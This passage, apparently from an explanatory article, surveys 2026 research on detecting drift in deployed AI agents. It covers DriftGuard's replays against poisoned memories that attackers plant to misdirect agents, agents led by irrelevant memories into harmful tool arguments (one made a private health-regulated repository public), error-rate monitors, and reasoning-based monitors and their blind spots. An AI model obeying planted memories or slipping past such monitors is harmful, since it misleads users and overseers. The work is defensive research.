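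The replay must also restore the situation in which the agent made its original choice. A parcel that was missing in March may have arrived since, and someone may have added to the customer's notes. If the agent makes a tool call that differs from the logged one, the log won't contain its result, so the team needs simulated tools that can respond to new calls. Alternatively, the team can give the agent the logged history up to each decision and record only the next call. This takes less work, but it doesn't show how small differences add up over a long task.

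#### DriftGuard

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use paired replays to find out which memory changed an agent's behaviour. Their main concern is poisoned memories, which an attacker plants to misdirect the agent. The procedure for each decision is:

1. Restore the state just before the agent acts, including its history, its tools and the four memories it retrieved.
2. Let the agent continue to the end of the task.
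3. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any suspicious instruction but keep the useful facts. Restore the state again and let the agent continue with the rewritten memory.
4. Record whether the next action changed in its tool, its arguments or the structure of its calls.
5. Record whether the rewrite stopped a successful attack, prevented a policy violation or turned a failed task into a success.
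6. Repeat the pair three times and take a majority vote on each of these four results.

Both runs in a pair use the same model, settings and random seed. Steps 4 and 5 distinguish a changed action from a changed outcome, which comparing tool shares can't do. An agent may choose a different tool and still complete the task safely.

Every memory needs its own replay, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore train a small language model on the replay results to predict the four results before the agent acts, which is about 20 times faster than replaying. The predictions are useful but far from perfect. On MPBench, the hardest of three benchmarks, about 4% of memories caused drift when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. The small model's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.24, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The best general-purpose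 model asked to rank the memories reached 0.13.

In a separate test with attacks that openly overrode the user's instructions, rewriting the flagged memories cut the attack success rate from 46.7% to 5.3%. Task success rose from 47.7% to 77.3%.

The outcome labels count improvements after the rewrite but ignore cases where the outcome got worse, so a harmless memory can appear harmful by chance. If an attack succeeded in half of all runs regardless of the memory, and the shared seed had no effect, a pair would show an improvement 25% of the time, and a majority of three pairs would do so 16% of the time. The method also changes one memory at a time, so it can miss two memories that cause harm only together.

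DriftGuard compares the same agent with and without a memory. To compare an old agent with a new one, a support team could adapt the design by restoring the state to what it was before a refund decision and changing only the prompt or the model.

### Harmless and harmful drift

MMD is symmetric, so a repair that cuts mistaken refunds from 10% of calls to 5% gives the same value as a fault that raises them from 5% to 10%. To judge harm, a team needs to know which behaviour is better, and neither sample contains that information.

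#### An agent that adapts

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes from one task to the next. They tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments, such as cinema booking and course registration. At 26 points they changed an environment without telling the agent, for example by moving a resource, altering a rule or changing which tools could complete an operation.

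The agents used more tool rounds just after a change, where a round is one turn in which the model makes one or more calls and receives the results. They averaged 10.72 rounds per task over the three tasks before a change, 12.70 in the first affected task and 11.21 in the fourth. A test on calls per task might report drift here, but the rise may be sound adaptation, since an agent that finds a directory missing should look for it.

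Other measurements suggest that the adaptation was real but incomplete. Huang and colleagues compared each agent's task score with and without its saved notes. When the structure of an environment changed, the advantage from notes fell by 36 points but almost fully recovered by the fourth affected task. When the usable tools changed, it fell by 37 points and was still 9 points below its earlier level. In a subset of 487 cases where the agent had recorded the old information correctly, the share of replacement information in its notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth.

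GPT-5.4 did not show the rise in tool rounds, yet its task score with notes was 15 out of 100, the lowest among the 17 commercial models. A team that took steady tool use as a sign that the agent was working well would have misjudged it. More activity also doesn't always mean that an agent is updating its notes. GPT-5.5 used more tool rounds after a change but made slightly fewer attempts to write to its notes.

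The experiment can't show how much of the rise came from the changes themselves, because the tasks before and after a change were different and the researchers didn't run the same tasks in an unchanged environment.

#### Harm in the arguments

Dabas and colleagues studied how irrelevant memories affect an agent. They gave the agent one tool per task, so harm could appear only in the arguments it passed to that tool. In one case, a memory that the user skims novels led the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

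The researchers listed in advance which values of each critical argument were worse, and counted only changes towards those values. This measures harm directly, whereas a distance between argument values would also count improvements. Memories of irrelevant habits caused far more of these harmful changes than neutral memories did.

The memories sometimes shared words with the tool's options, which could have caused part of the effect. Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between tasks to remove the overlap. After the swap, the excess over neutral memories was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

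They also scanned the descriptions of 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having vulnerable arguments. Using copies of these tools, they could induce harmful changes in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. One change made a private code repository public, although the code fell under health-privacy rules. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of worse values from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. Like the earlier results, these rates describe a worst case.

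#### More requests, more mistakes

Drift in the requests alone can do harm too. Suppose 4% of the support agent's refunds are mistakes. In the reference period, 1,000 calls include 50 refunds and about 2 mistakes. If refund requests triple, there will be 150 refunds and about 6 mistakes. The agent is as accurate as before, but its mistakes cost the company three times as much.

### Monitoring the error rate

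If a team mainly cares about mistakes, it can monitor them directly by having people check a small random sample of the agent's work. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make such checks more informative by combining them with a model's judgements of many unchecked items. Their method, PPRM, estimates the error rate as

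judge's error rate on unchecked items + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on checked items

Suppose an automatic judge finds errors in 8% of 1,500 unchecked conversations. In another 100 conversations that people have checked, people find errors in 12 and the judge finds errors in 9. The estimated error rate is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%. This correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes the estimate more precise. The full method also adjusts the judge's weight based on its past accuracy.

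PPRM tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, so the false-alarm limit covers the entire run. A change that doesn't raise the error rate should not cause an alarm, apart from the false alarms this limit allows.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had 1 item labelled with the correct answer and 15 unlabelled items. They added harder questions from step 200, and the true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only the labelled items. Using the unlabelled items therefore shortened the delay from 250 steps to about 220. The alarm came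 earlier with a stronger judge, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge.

The gain is modest, and the experiments used a lenient default false-alarm limit of 25% over a run. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

Averaging over the entire history also makes the monitor slower to react to a change the longer it runs. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. The true average passes the limit within 67 steps if the jump comes after 200 healthy steps, but takes 3,000 steps if it comes after 9,000. A team could restart the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

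The checked items must be a random sample. If people review only conversations that led to a complaint, the correction will reflect those conversations instead of normal traffic. For the support agent, the team would also have to define what counts as an error. Checking only whether refunds were justified would miss customers who should have received a refund but didn't.

Distribution tests don't need these labels and can show which requests or tools changed. A team can use the error rate to judge harm and the distribution tests to help find its cause.

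### Stable outputs and changed reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) object in *Recursive Governance* that tests on outputs can miss a change in an agent's reasoning. Their example is an agent that approves 73% of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons. Someone who understood the new reasons might exploit them.

A conditional test answers part of this objection because it compares the agent's decisions given the application. If the new reasons lead the agent to approve different applicants, the test can detect the change even though the overall approval rate is still 73%. The agent's reasons can also change without changing its decision on any application so far. For example, it might have switched from judging income to judging postcode in a period when both would have led to the same decisions. No test on those applications and decisions can detect the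 switch, but testing the agent on artificial applications with a high income and a poor postcode could.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. They embed the reasoning from approved runs, using at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, and compare the average embedding with that of the latest 100 runs. Comparing averages can miss a change in spread.

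The threshold comes from repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs. Splitting the approved runs into equal halves instead made the threshold too strict, and the test flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents.

Narayanan and Nagaraj accept that a model's written reasoning is only a proxy for how it reached its answer, and either may change without the other. Their evidence is also limited to a simulation of 17 agents, which used random vectors in place of embedded text and involved no language model. The monitor flagged all 7 altered agents and none of the 10 unchanged ones, but the planted changes were large.

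Their rule for responding to an alarm could work with any distance. If the distance is above the threshold but at most 1.5 times it, the agent keeps running while a person reads a random sample of recent runs. If the distance goes higher, or if the smaller excess lasts beyond a set number of days, the agent is suspended until it passes its tests again. Most false alarms therefore require some reading by the team but don't interrupt the service.
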